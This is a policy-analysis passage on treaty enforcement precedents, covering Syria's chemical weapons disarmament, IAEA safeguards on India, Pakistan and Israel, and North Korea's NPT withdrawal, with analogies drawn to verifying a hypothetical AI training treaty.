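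The team was in Damascus preparing for other site visits when the rockets hit Ghouta on 21 August. To investigate there, it needed a new agreement with the government, which it got on 25 August, and separate arrangements with the opposition forces that held the area. According to the United Nations (2013) report on Ghouta, published three weeks later, investigators worked during daily ceasefires and had two hours in one suburb and five and a half in two others. A sniper also fired on their convoy. They still collected 30 environmental samples and took blood, urine and hair from 34 survivors. The report found "clear and convincing evidence" that rockets carrying sarin were used.

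In seven and a half hours on the ground, the inspectors gathered enough evidence to prove a chemical attack, which is an argument for getting inspectors in on almost any terms. But they were in the city partly by luck. Their task was only to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons, so their report named no culprit.

### Joining under threat of airstrikes

President Obama said on 31 August that the United States should strike Syrian government targets and that he would ask Congress for authorisation. On 9 September Syria's foreign minister accepted a Russian proposal to place the weapons under international control. Obama asked Congress to postpone the vote, and on 14 September the United States and Russia agreed a framework for destroying the arsenal. Syria deposited its accession to the Convention the same day, two weeks after Obama called for strikes. It had insisted for years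 on a regional bargain with Israel, but joined without one.

Using a threat of force to bring Syria into the Chemical Weapons Convention set an unattractive precedent. The UN Charter prohibits such threats except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority, and under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty concluded because of an unlawful threat of force is void. Syria did not try to escape the Chemical Weapons Convention on this ground, and its ally Russia had helped arrange the accession. But the method depended on Syria being weak enough to threaten, and nobody could credibly bring a nuclear power with an AI programme into a treaty this way.

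### What joining changed

A state normally becomes a party to the Convention 30 days after it deposits its accession. Syria declared that it would apply the rules provisionally in the meantime and invited the OPCW to come at once. On 27 September the OPCW's Executive Council adopted a special timetable, and the Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 2118, which ordered Syria to follow it. Al-Bab's *Syria* reproduces both texts. Inspections had to begin by 1 October, and Syria had to destroy its production equipment by 1 November and eliminate all of its chemical weapons material and equipment by the middle of 2014.

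The inspectors also received stronger powers in Syria than the Convention gives them elsewhere. Syria had to grant them an "immediate and unfettered" right to inspect any site. Any party to the Convention could name a suspicious location, and the inspectors had to visit it unless the OPCW's Director-General considered the visit unwarranted or consultations settled the matter. This procedure was much simpler than a challenge inspection. The OPCW specified that its decision set no precedent.

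Syria now had obligations under both the Convention and Resolution 2118, which Russia had voted for and could have vetoed. In the resolution, the Council also "decides" to impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria breaches its obligations. The Congressional Research Service overstated this clause by describing it as authorising such measures. The clause specified no measures, so the Council would have to adopt another resolution to impose any, and Russia could veto it.

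At first the arrangement worked well. Ships carried about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals out of Syria during its civil war, and other states destroyed them. The OPCW has verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared. While Syria was outside the Convention, no sanctions or export controls had removed close to this amount.

### Further attacks, and the vetoes

Syria's declaration was false. OPCW's 152nd monthly report on Syria, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), counts 26 issues that inspectors have raised since 2014. Syria had resolved seven of them. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions. The inspectors had an unlimited right to inspect, but they had not found the hidden stocks because they needed to know where to look and depended on a hostile government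 for documents, witnesses and safe passage.

The attacks also continued. L'Orient Today reports that investigators concluded government forces had used sarin and chlorine barrel bombs in attacks that killed or injured thousands. Syria and Russia denied this. Chlorine was particularly hard to control because it has many peaceful uses, such as treating water, and a country can lawfully keep large amounts of it. The Convention bans it only when someone intends it as a weapon, so a full inventory of chlorine tanks would not have shown which ones the air force planned to drop.

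In 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, created a joint investigation with the OPCW to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. It blamed the Syrian government for several attacks and Islamic State for others. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions based on these findings, although Resolution 2118 had promised such a step. That October Russia vetoed an extension of the investigation's mandate, two days before the investigators reported that the government was responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. UN News' *Proof of chemical weapons use in Syria* records that Russia blocked a renewal with another veto in November. The investigation then closed. Russia argued that the investigators had used flawed methods and had not visited key sites, but it did not let a reformed version continue on terms that most of the Council could accept.

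An earlier veto stopped the Security Council from referring Syria to the International Criminal Court. Syria has never been a party to the Rome Statute, so without a referral the Court had no general jurisdiction over crimes committed on Syrian territory. Joining the Chemical Weapons Convention had not changed that. The Statute allows the Council to refer a situation in a non-party to the Court, as it did for Sudan in 2005 and Libya in 2011. In May 2014 France proposed a referral for Syria, covering crimes by all sides. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members voted for it, but Russia and China vetoed it.

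In December 2016 the General Assembly created a partial substitute, a body known as the IIIM, to collect evidence for prosecutors in national courts. The IIIM cannot try anyone itself, but by the end of January 2026 it had received 544 requests for help from 17 jurisdictions, according to its *General Assembly Briefing on Syria*.

### What the other parties could still do

Russia has no veto in the OPCW. Every party has a vote in the Conference of the States Parties, and if the Conference cannot reach consensus, it can decide matters of substance by two thirds of those present and voting. In June 2018 it voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. Russia had ended an earlier effort to do this with its veto in the Security Council seven months before.

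In its first report, in April 2020, the new team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin twice and chlorine once at Ltamenah in March 2017. In 2024 the team also attributed a 2015 mustard gas attack to Islamic State. After the Ltamenah report, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the attacks, declare its remaining weapons and resolve the open questions about its original declaration, but Syria did none of these.

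In April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's right to vote, to stand for the Executive Council and to hold office in the OPCW. The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, and Russia, China and Iran were among those against, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. No member had received this penalty before. *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, by Fadel Abdulghany of the Syrian Network for Human Rights, explains that the Convention allows the Conference to suspend the rights of a party that has failed to carry out a request to correct a breach. Syria kept its membership, its seat in meetings and all of its obligations.

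In November 2023 the Conference went further and recommended collective measures, by 69 votes to 10 with 45 abstentions. It asked parties to prevent transfers of certain chemicals, equipment and technology to Syria, and to support criminal investigations. Most governments could already have refused such transfers as retorsion. The recommendation mainly gave them a common list of items to withhold and a finding of breach to justify withholding them.

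| Conduct | Obligation? | Authority to find a breach? | Action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possession before joining | None under the Convention | None | Trade limits and other retorsion; in the end, a threat of force |
| Use before joining | Yes, under the 1925 Protocol and customary law | A UN team, once Syria admitted it, could confirm use but not name the user | Possible in the Council, subject to a veto |
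| Possession and use after joining | Yes, under the Convention and Resolution 2118 | The OPCW throughout; the joint investigation until 2017; the OPCW's own attribution team from 2018 | Russia blocked Council sanctions; parties suspended rights and recommended collective measures |

Before October 2013 the parties had no equivalent of the measures in the last row. They could not catch Syria in a false declaration, because it did not have to make one, and they could not suspend voting rights it did not have. The difference should not be overstated, though, because the Assad government changed nothing after it lost its vote. A state willing to use sarin on its own towns will probably not give up its weapons to regain voting rights.

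### After the change of government

After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, Syria's membership in the Convention mattered in a way that the penalties had not. Treaty obligations bind the state and survive a change of government, so the new authorities were legally bound to comply. The OPCW already had a mandate to inspect and a list of 19 unresolved issues. If Syria had stayed outside the Convention, the inspectors would have needed a new invitation, and the new government could have kept any chemical weapons it found.

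Inspectors returned in March 2025. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW has information about more than 100 others that may have been involved in the programme. By May 2026 its teams had visited over 20 locations, interviewed former weapons experts and received 37 boxes of documents. That month they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals and equipment. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first declared chemical weapons destroyed in Syria since 2014, as Ibrahim (2026) reported in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* for the Syrian state news agency.

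These discoveries confirm that the inspectors were right to distrust the old declaration. They also show how much the inspectors depended on the government's cooperation. The inspectors had about the same legal rights in 2016 as in 2026, but in 2026 the government was handing over its archives.

Under the 2021 decision, Syria could regain its rights only after completing all three measures set in 2020. It had not done so, but in November 2025 the Conference let the Executive Council restore the rights on the basis of "any progress made" (OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic*, 2025). This decision, too, stated that it set no precedent. Syria added weapons and sites to its declaration in June 2026, and on 9 July the Council restored its rights by consensus, with 19 issues still open. That seems sensible as a reward for a cooperative government, but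 a future violator may expect the same leniency.

### An undeclared AI training site

If satellite images showed a large new data centre in a country outside an AI treaty, and intelligence suggested that its owners were training a model above the treaty's cap, that country would be in Syria's position before October 2013, but other countries would have a weaker legal basis for acting. Syria was accountable for using its chemical weapons because older law already banned their use, and that ban gave the UN a reason to send a team. No comparable rule bans training a large model, so the treaty's members could do little beyond sending letters, watching by satellite and refusing to sell chips.

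If the country is a party, failing to declare the site is already a breach, regardless of what its computers are used for. Another party could request a challenge inspection, which one draft agreement on superintelligence also provides for. If the government refused, a treaty body that decided by majority could record the refusal, suspend the country's vote and recommend that members stop supplying chips, even while a veto blocked the Security Council. To allow this, the drafters would need to copy the OPCW's voting rules rather than the consensus rule of the autonomous weapons talks. Syria also relied on Russia's veto, whereas China, Russia or the United States could use its own, and none of them would care much about losing a vote in an AI agency if it thought the model was worth the trouble.

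Inspectors of an AI treaty would have more trouble finding evidence than inspectors in Syria did. In 2025 and 2026, inspectors in Syria could still detect chemical warfare agents in decaying buried barrels. A training run leaves no such residue. Its operators can copy the finished model to another site and erase the logs within hours. The chips would remain, but like chlorine they have legitimate uses, so finding them would not show a violation. Negotiating access took the UN 150 days in 2013, which is long enough to finish many training runs. Inspectors of an AI treaty would therefore need monitoring equipment in large data centres before any suspicion arose, and a non-party would have no duty to install it.

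## India, Pakistan and Israel: nuclear programmes that never came under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

A state outside a treaty can still choose to let inspectors into some of its sites. India, Pakistan and Israel all have nuclear weapons and have never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but for decades each has admitted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to facilities it has agreed to open. India, which has gone furthest, agreed between 2005 and 2008 to open more of its reactors, and in return the main nuclear exporters lifted their restrictions on selling to it. People still argue about whether the exporters conceded too much.

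### The treaty's bargain

The NPT, in force since 1970, divides its parties into two classes. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council count as nuclear-weapon states because they built and tested a nuclear explosive before 1 January 1967. They may keep their weapons, but must not help others to acquire them and promise to negotiate on disarmament. Every other party gives up nuclear weapons and accepts inspections. In return, it keeps the right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and can expect to trade in the technology. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) counts 191 parties, including North Korea, whose withdrawal in 2003 is still legally disputed.

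India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven years after the NPT's cut-off date for recognised nuclear-weapon states. India, Pakistan and Israel could therefore join only by giving up their arsenals, whereas China and France, which had tested before the cut-off, kept theirs when they joined in 1992. Hibbs (2024), in *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?*, explains that India and Pakistan stayed out for reasons of national security, but that their nuclear leaders have also called the treaty discrimination by rich states against poor ones. Their complaint is fair as far as the date is concerned, since the chemical weapons ban, which also made Syria give up its arsenal, demands the same of every party.

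### What a party must open

A non-nuclear-weapon state that joins the NPT must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The state declares all its uranium and plutonium, keeps accounts of where the material goes and reports any changes. Inspectors check these accounts against their own counts and measurements, and use seals and cameras to watch the material between visits. If a reactor's records list 100 spent fuel assemblies and the inspectors find 98, the state has to explain where the other two went.

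The duty covers all nuclear material, so hiding any of it is a breach. In June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iran, a party to the NPT, had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three locations. Hiroshima Prefecture (2026) reports in its yearly review of nuclear policy that Iran had never credibly explained particles of man-made uranium found at undeclared sites.

A comprehensive agreement works better for checking declared material than for finding hidden material. Many states have therefore added an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. In 2024, according to the IAEA, 182 states had comprehensive agreements in force and 137 of them also had the Protocol. For 75 of those 137, the agency concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities", which is its strongest finding. For another 61, it reached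 that conclusion only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had any undeclared material.

Even full safeguards do not guarantee access. After Israel and the United States attacked Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) noted a year later that the agency had been unable to reach any conclusion for 2025 about material previously declared at several Iranian facilities. The EU also insisted that Iran's safeguards agreement remained in force and that Iran could not suspend it. India has never agreed to open some of its reactors to inspectors, so nobody can make the same argument about them.

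### What the three outsiders open

The IAEA is older than the NPT and legally separate from it, so a state can make an agreement with the agency without joining the treaty. Israel and Pakistan have agreements, based on the IAEA document INFCIRC/66, that cover only particular facilities, materials or equipment. India has a newer, separate agreement that also covers only the facilities India lists.

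Agreements of this kind grew out of trade. A country that sold a reactor wanted to know that its export would not be used to make a bomb, so it made inspection a condition of the sale. The inspectors followed that export and had no rights over the rest of the buyer's programme. The IAEA's list of India's agreements includes a 1971 agreement involving Canada, a 1977 agreement for heavy water from the Soviet Union, and a 1988 agreement for a Soviet nuclear power station.

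The table shows how many facilities each state has opened to inspection and how many warheads it has built outside the agreements. The warhead figures are estimates from Kristensen and Korda (2026), *World nuclear forces*. The facility counts are from Hiroshima Prefecture and are as of the end of 2023.

| State | Warheads, January 2026 | Facilities under IAEA safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| India | About 190 | 11 power reactors, 3 fuel fabrication plants, 2 storage facilities |
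| Pakistan | About 170 | 7 power reactors, 2 research reactors, 1 storage facility |
| Israel | About 90 | 1 research reactor |

At the listed facilities, inspectors can check records and measure material much as they would in a party to the NPT. They have no rights elsewhere in these countries, so they cannot visit the plants that make material for weapons, ask how much plutonium the military holds, or look for secret sites. India has had a weak Additional Protocol since July 2014. It requires India to provide some information but, unlike the standard version, does not give inspectors extra access to other locations. Israel and Pakistan have not begun to negotiate a protocol.

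Because of these limits, the IAEA can draw conclusions only about what it is allowed to inspect. For 2024 it concluded that items in India, Israel and Pakistan "to which safeguards had been applied remained in peaceful activities". This can be true of Pakistan even though it has about 170 warheads, because the conclusion covers only what Pakistan opened to inspection. It means that nobody diverted material from the inspected reactors, but a reader could easily mistake it for an assurance about the whole country.

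In 2025 Israel stepped up construction at a new site at its nuclear research centre near Dimona, and it has not disclosed the purpose. Kristensen and Korda think it may be building a new heavy water reactor to produce plutonium. Iran would break its safeguards agreement if it built such a reactor in secret, but Israel has no obligation to declare one, and inspectors cannot demand to see the site.

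Israel still opens only one research reactor to IAEA inspectors, though other states have asked it to accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. In 1988 the General Conference of IAEA members requested a study of how safeguards might work in the Middle East, pending Israel's acceptance of full safeguards. The conference made Middle East safeguards a separate agenda item in 1991, according to a United Nations background paper (2025).

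Joining the NPT does not always mean more inspection. The five nuclear-weapon states choose which civilian facilities to offer for safeguards, and they can later withdraw material. Hiroshima Prefecture's list for 2024 has two facilities in China, one in Russia, one in the United States and 16 in India, which is not a party to the treaty. All eight countries keep their weapons plants closed to inspectors. The treaty permits the five to do so, while India, Pakistan and Israel never accepted a duty to open theirs.

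India, Pakistan and Israel have some obligations, but these come from their own agreements with the IAEA. If Pakistan took fuel from an inspected reactor to make a bomb, it would break its agreement, and the agency could report the breach. The agreement doesn't cover fuel from reactors closed to inspectors, so Pakistan could make a bomb with that fuel without breaking it.

### How the suppliers responded

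India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor supplied by Canada, using heavy water from the United States. Both countries had provided these for peaceful use. India argued that it had tested a "peaceful nuclear device". According to Hibbs, the Canadian agreement may have allowed such a device, but the American one did not, and the State Department had concluded four years earlier that it amounted to a weapon.

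Seven countries with nuclear technology, including Canada, France, the Soviet Union and the United States, responded in 1975 by creating the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It now has 48 members, who decide by consensus. The group is voluntary and not based on a treaty. Under its guidelines, members should sell listed nuclear items only if the buyer's government promises not to use them in explosives and accepts checks that they are used peacefully.

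At first, members could still sell reactors to India and Pakistan if inspectors monitored the items sold. In 1992, at American urging, the group began requiring safeguards on *all* of a buyer's nuclear material, unless the buyer was one of the five nuclear-weapon states. A non-party could still lawfully refuse these safeguards, but then it could not buy from the group's members. This was retorsion, so the suppliers did not need to show that India or Pakistan had broken any rule.

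The restrictions did not stop India or Pakistan. Both developed their own technology, bought what they could in defiance of the guidelines, and tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Pakistan also became a supplier. In 2004 it confirmed that Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in its programme, had passed on enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Much of that technology had been stolen from Europe.

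Some members also sold to outsiders despite the 1992 rule. Russia supplied fuel for an Indian power plant, arguing that cutting it off would be unsafe. China kept exporting reactors to Pakistan, saying it had made all the supply agreements before 1992. Many other members objected, but neither country stopped.

Restrictions on nuclear trade seem to have hurt India's civilian programme more than its weapons programme. India campaigned against them for three decades, and by the 2000s it wanted them lifted badly enough to bargain, which gave the United States something to offer.

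### The US-India agreement, 2005 to 2008

President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced the plan in July 2005. The Bush administration wanted closer ties with India as a counterweight to China, but American law had blocked nuclear cooperation since the 1974 test. To resume cooperation, the two governments needed a plan for India's reactors, a new American law, a safeguards agreement with the IAEA and an exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules.

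India began by separating its civilian reactors from the rest. Its March 2006 plan would put 14 of its 22 reactors under safeguards by 2014, according to Amritt's *India to place 14 nuclear energy reactors under IAEA safeguards*. Six of the 14 were already under safeguards, so the plan added eight, and the remaining eight reactors stayed outside safeguards. The additions came in pairs, starting with two newly built reactors in Rajasthan, followed by two more there in 2010, two at Kakrapar in 2012 and two at Narora in 2014.

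India itself decided which reactors to classify as civilian. The United States wanted the fast breeders on the civilian list, but India refused, as Dawn's *Facts on India's N-plants* reported. These reactors can produce more plutonium fuel than they consume, so they have an obvious military use. Even if they never supply plutonium for a warhead, inspectors cannot confirm it.

The US Congress passed the necessary exception to its nuclear trade law in December 2006, and negotiators settled the text of the cooperation agreement in 2007. On 1 August 2008 the IAEA's Board approved a new safeguards agreement for India, a single framework to which India could add facilities over time. Its preamble said that India might take "corrective measures" if foreign fuel supplies failed. Critics worried that these could include withdrawing reactors from safeguards.

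The last step was the hardest because every member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group had to agree. The United States was asking them to waive for India alone the condition it had persuaded them to adopt in 1992. Hibbs writes that Washington had to put direct pressure on some members. India again pledged to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing, and on 6 September 2008 the group granted the exemption. India could now import nuclear items for peaceful use without opening its whole programme to inspection. It did not have to join the NPT, limit its arsenal or stop producing material for weapons.

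### Did the suppliers get enough in return?

Defenders of the agreement argue that India already had the bomb, that more than thirty years of restrictions had not changed that, and that India was not going to disarm to join the NPT. In their view, the realistic choice was between inspecting a few reactors and inspecting more than twice as many. The agreement also gave India a reason to support export controls it had long regarded as the work of a cartel, and to be careful about its own exports.

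This is a fair argument, but the number of reactors makes the gain look larger than it was. India chose which reactors to open and kept back those it thought it might need for weapons. Inspections usefully make it harder to divert material from the opened reactors, but they do little to limit a weapons programme that has its own.

Critics have argued that the agreement may even have helped the weapons programme, because India mines only a limited amount of uranium. Suppose, with invented figures, that India mined 500 tonnes a year and its power reactors used 400, leaving 100 tonnes for weapons material. If imports then supplied 250 of the 400 tonnes, 350 tonnes of Indian uranium would be available for the military. The military would have more uranium even if every imported tonne stayed in peaceful use, as promised. Imports could not meet all the civilian demand in this example, because the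 power reactors closed to inspectors would still need Indian uranium.

It is harder to show that India has used the extra uranium this way. Its warhead stockpile grew slightly in 2025, but Pakistan built an arsenal of nearly the same size without any exemption. Warhead production also depends on a country's reactors, its reprocessing plants and how many warheads its government wants. The agreement removed one possible limit on India's arsenal, but the warhead totals do not show whether that limit would have kept the arsenal smaller.

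The other main objection is that India's exemption was unfair to the states that had joined the NPT. They had given up nuclear weapons and opened all their nuclear material to inspection, partly in return for access to nuclear trade. In 1995, when the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, they also agreed that new nuclear supplies should require full safeguards. In 2008, India got access to the trade while keeping its weapons, so states that had kept their side of the bargain could reasonably ask what they had gained by joining.

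India's exemption had not led any party to announce its withdrawal from the treaty by early 2026. The only state ever to have done so was North Korea, five years before the exemption. But few governments could copy India even if they wanted to, because they would have to build a bomb, survive decades of restrictions and be valuable enough to a great power for it to lobby on their behalf. The exemption may have done more damage by causing resentment among parties, and by weakening the case for asking them to accept further inspections, than by encouraging states to leave.

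### The dispute over India's membership

India next sought to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which would let it help write the rules. It applied in 2016 with American support, and Pakistan also applied, encouraged by China. When the group met in Seoul that June, the Chinese official Wang Qun said that applicants must have signed the NPT and called this requirement "a pillar", according to ARY News' *China rejects bending rule for India to join nuclear club*.

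The group's own rules are less strict. Guidance from 2001 treats compliance with the NPT as one factor among others, and France was a founding member while still outside the treaty. China is also Pakistan's ally and India's rival, so its motives were probably mixed. ARY News' *China leads resistance to India joining nuclear export club* lists Austria, Ireland, New Zealand, South Africa and Turkey among the other opponents. Dawn reported that most of the opponents wanted criteria that would apply equally to all states and objected to a special arrangement for an American ally.

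India wants the Nuclear Suppliers Group to judge its application on India's own record, while Pakistan wants one set of criteria for every state outside the NPT. The group admits members by consensus, so each country fears that the other would join first and block its entry. Rafael Grossi, a former chairman of the group who now heads the IAEA, worked with American officials on criteria meant to cover all future applicants, but some members thought they favoured India. The group has not admitted either country. In January 2026 an Indian think tank listed the consensus rule and China's opposition among the obstacles (CAPSS, 2026).

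India can wait to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group because the exemption it received in September 2008 already gives it most of the benefits of membership. The group's consensus rule keeps India out, but it also protects the exemption, because a single member could block an attempt to revoke it even if India stopped cooperating. By granting the exemption, the suppliers therefore gave up most of their leverage as a group, although each government can still refuse to sell to India.

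In September 2018, India said it would put four more reactors under safeguards, bringing the total to 26 facilities, according to GKToday's *India decides to place four more reactors under International Atomic Energy Agency*. That is well above the 16 in Hiroshima Prefecture's review. Part of the difference may be reactors that India had listed but not yet finished.

The trade itself has been disappointing. India planned 12 new nuclear plants with American and French companies, but by late 2024 none had materialised. Hibbs reports that officials in the supplier countries blamed India's rules on accident liability more than its position outside the NPT. EurAsian Times' *China's "Nuclear Veto" Remains India's Greatest NSG Obstacle* explains that the SHANTI Act, passed in 2025, makes it easier for foreign companies to enter the market. In August 2026 India had 24 power reactors operating and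 nine under construction, according to Telangana Today's *Nine nuclear reactors under construction as India advances to 100 GW capacity* (2026).

### Opening only the commercial data centres

A state outside an AI treaty might offer the same kind of bargain. Suppose it has ten large data centres, seven commercial and three military. It opens the seven to inspectors, who check that no company trains a model above the treaty's limit, and in return the parties let it buy advanced chips. After a year the inspectors could report that they had found no forbidden training in the seven centres, but they would not know whether the army had trained such a model in one of the other three, or whether there was an eleventh centre.

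India's uranium problem would recur with chips if a state outside the treaty made some of its own. The state could put imported chips in its commercial data centres and send the domestic ones to the military. Inspectors could then account for every imported chip by serial number while the military's computing power kept growing.

Civilian and military AI would also be harder to separate than civilian and military nuclear programmes. Under nuclear safeguards, plutonium produced in an inspected reactor stays under inspection, and any removal shows up as a loss in the accounts. A company could train a model to just below the limit in a data centre open to inspection, then give a copy to the army, which could continue the training in secret. The original would still be on the company's servers and every chip would still be in its rack. To catch this, inspectors would have to control copies of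 the model as well as count the hardware, which companies would not welcome.

Partial inspection would still be useful if the closed centres were small. Other states could estimate their size from satellite images, power supply and known chip purchases. Inspecting the other seven centres would cover most of the danger if the three military centres together had too little computing power to train a model above the limit in a reasonable time, but very little of it if those three held half the country's chips. The parties would therefore do better to demand access to every data centre above a certain size than to let the state choose which ones count as civilian.

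Parties to an AI treaty should also be able to stop selling chips to a state outside it. The nuclear suppliers gave India a standing exemption that they can withdraw only by consensus. Parties to an AI treaty could instead approve chip sales for one year at a time and make each renewal depend on continued access for inspectors, so that a single friendly government could not keep sales going after access ended. Even then, states that had opened all their data centres, including military ones, would want to know why an outsider could buy the same chips in return for less access. The parties could offer the outsider fewer or older chips, but that would also give it less reason to admit inspectors.

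## North Korea's withdrawal and the Security Council orders that bind non-parties

Unlike India, Pakistan and Israel, North Korea joined the NPT, in 1985. It announced in January 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a nuclear device less than four years later. The UN Security Council then ordered it to give up its weapons and to behave as if it were still in the treaty. North Korea has ignored the orders, but they show how the Council can bind a state to rules it has rejected.

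### Giving notice

Under Article X of the NPT, a party may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and explain what the events were. The withdrawing state decides for itself whether the events meet this test. Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, thinks customary law may require it to decide in good faith, but the treaty does not appoint anyone to check.

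*NPT Withdrawal*, an Arms Control Association article, explains that the notice period is supposed to give the Security Council time to deal with a withdrawal that might threaten peace. North Korea gave the Council only one day to do so.

North Korea first gave notice of withdrawal on 12 March 1993, during a dispute with the IAEA. Samples suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared, so the agency asked to visit two waste sites, and North Korea refused. The agency then demanded a special inspection, using that power for the first time, according to the International Peace Institute (2010). Bunn and Timerbaev (2005) report that North Korea's notice justified leaving by citing a military exercise that it found threatening and what it called the inspectors' lack of objectivity.

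The United States opened talks, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal notice one day before it would have taken effect. In October 1994 the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its plutonium facilities under IAEA monitoring in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the oil deliveries stopped. That December, North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and expelled its inspectors.

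On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day. It called the withdrawal self-defence against the United States and said it had "no intention to produce nuclear weapons" (PBS, 2003).

### Whether North Korea really left

North Korea argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993, so it owed only one more day. The argument is weak. The law of treaties lets a state revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect, but nothing in Article X lets a state pause the notice for ten years and serve the rest later. If it did, any party could serve most of its notice during one crisis and leave on a day's notice in the next. North Korea also had new complaints in 2003, including an alleged American plan for a pre-emptive nuclear attack, which the other parties had not had three months to consider.

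A defective notice does not necessarily make the withdrawal void. Kirgis points out that Article X words the three months' notice as a promise, not a condition for leaving. On that reading, North Korea broke its promise but still left, either at once or when the three months ran out. Most observers accept 10 April 2003 as the date, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*, although the treaty's parties have never said so. But Japan said that month that it still considered North Korea bound by the treaty, VOA reported.

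The parties have since avoided deciding whether North Korea is still a member of the treaty. At a preparatory meeting in spring 2003, the chairman kept North Korea's nameplate in his custody. Either answer would be awkward for them. Saying yes would mean that the treaty has a member with dozens of nuclear warheads, and saying no would mean that a state can break the rules for years and then leave when inspectors catch it. In May 2026, North Korea's UN envoy repeated that the treaty does not bind the country, according to SpaceWar's *North Korea says not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026).

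North Korea did not conclude its safeguards agreement with the IAEA until 1992, and the agreement remains in force only while North Korea is a party to the NPT. If its withdrawal from the treaty was valid, inspectors lost their right of access on the day it took effect.

### Breaches committed before leaving

Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, withdrawal ends a state's future obligations but not the legal consequences of its earlier acts, including breaches. The Security Council confirmed this for the NPT in Resolution 1887 of 2009. North Korea therefore remains responsible for hiding plutonium and refusing inspections while it was a party. Its nuclear tests came later, so if the withdrawal was valid, they did not breach the NPT.

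This liability has had little practical value. The NPT has no provision for sending disputes to a court, and North Korea has not accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Another state would also have to show what it had lost. Kirgis says a state harmed by the missing notice could claim reparation "in theory".

Liability would be even less effective against a state that followed the rules until it left. Suppose a party to an AI treaty bought 200,000 advanced chips for permitted uses, gave proper notice, and started a forbidden training run the day after its withdrawal took effect. It would never have breached the treaty, and it would still have the chips. Resolution 1887 encouraged nuclear exporters to reserve a contractual right to demand their goods back if the buyer ended its safeguards agreement. Chip exporters could do the same, though it would be hard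 to recover the chips from an unwilling government. The draft agreement on superintelligence has its own withdrawal terms.

Iran could be the next state to leave the NPT. In November 2026 the head of an Iranian parliamentary committee said that several withdrawal bills were ready and awaited a decision by the leadership (RIA Novosti, *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат*, 2026). ESIL's *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* argues that, outside the treaty, Iran would face no more substantive legal challenge from other governments or the IAEA over its nuclear programme than India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan do. That is broadly right about the NPT, but it omits the Security Council, which has separately made North Korea's programme unlawful.

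### How the Council binds a state outside a treaty

Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, which opens Chapter VII, the Security Council first determines that a situation threatens the peace. It can then impose measures that do not involve force under Article 41, such as an embargo, or authorise force under Article 42. All UN members have agreed, under Article 25, to carry out the Council's decisions. A resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from a permanent member.

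Article 103 gives the Charter priority over other treaties when they conflict. In 1992, the Security Council ordered Libya to hand over two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie, but Libya argued that a convention on aviation security let it try them at home. The International Court of Justice declined to protect Libya from the order, because the duty to obey the Council appeared to prevail over the convention. Similarly, a government could not use a trade agreement to justify selling goods that the Council had embargoed.

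The Council used these powers against North Korea on 14 October 2006, five days after the country's first nuclear test. In Resolution 1718, it demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal and return to the NPT. It also ordered North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons and programmes, follow the rules for NPT parties, and give the IAEA whatever access to people, documents and sites the agency considered necessary.

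*Security Council Resolution 1718 on North Korea's Nuclear Test* (Paulus and Müller, 2006) explains that the Council copied the NPT's obligations into an order of its own rather than making North Korea a party to the treaty again. The order is stricter than the treaty in one respect, because a state can withdraw from the NPT but not from a Chapter VII resolution. The dispute over North Korea's 2003 withdrawal now matters much less, because the order binds North Korea whether or not the NPT still does.

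Some lawyers object that Chapter VII is meant for temporary measures in a crisis, not for permanently settling a state's rights. Paulus and Müller reply that the resolution addressed a specific threat, and that the Council had imposed similar disarmament duties on Iraq in 1991 without much opposition from other states. They also reject the argument from sovereign equality, because North Korea joined the UN freely and the Charter gives the Council this power. That seems legally right, but it means that a state's position depends on the Council's politics. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the Council condemned them and urged them to join the NPT, but it did not invoke Chapter VII or impose sanctions.

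### The resolutions from 2006 to 2017

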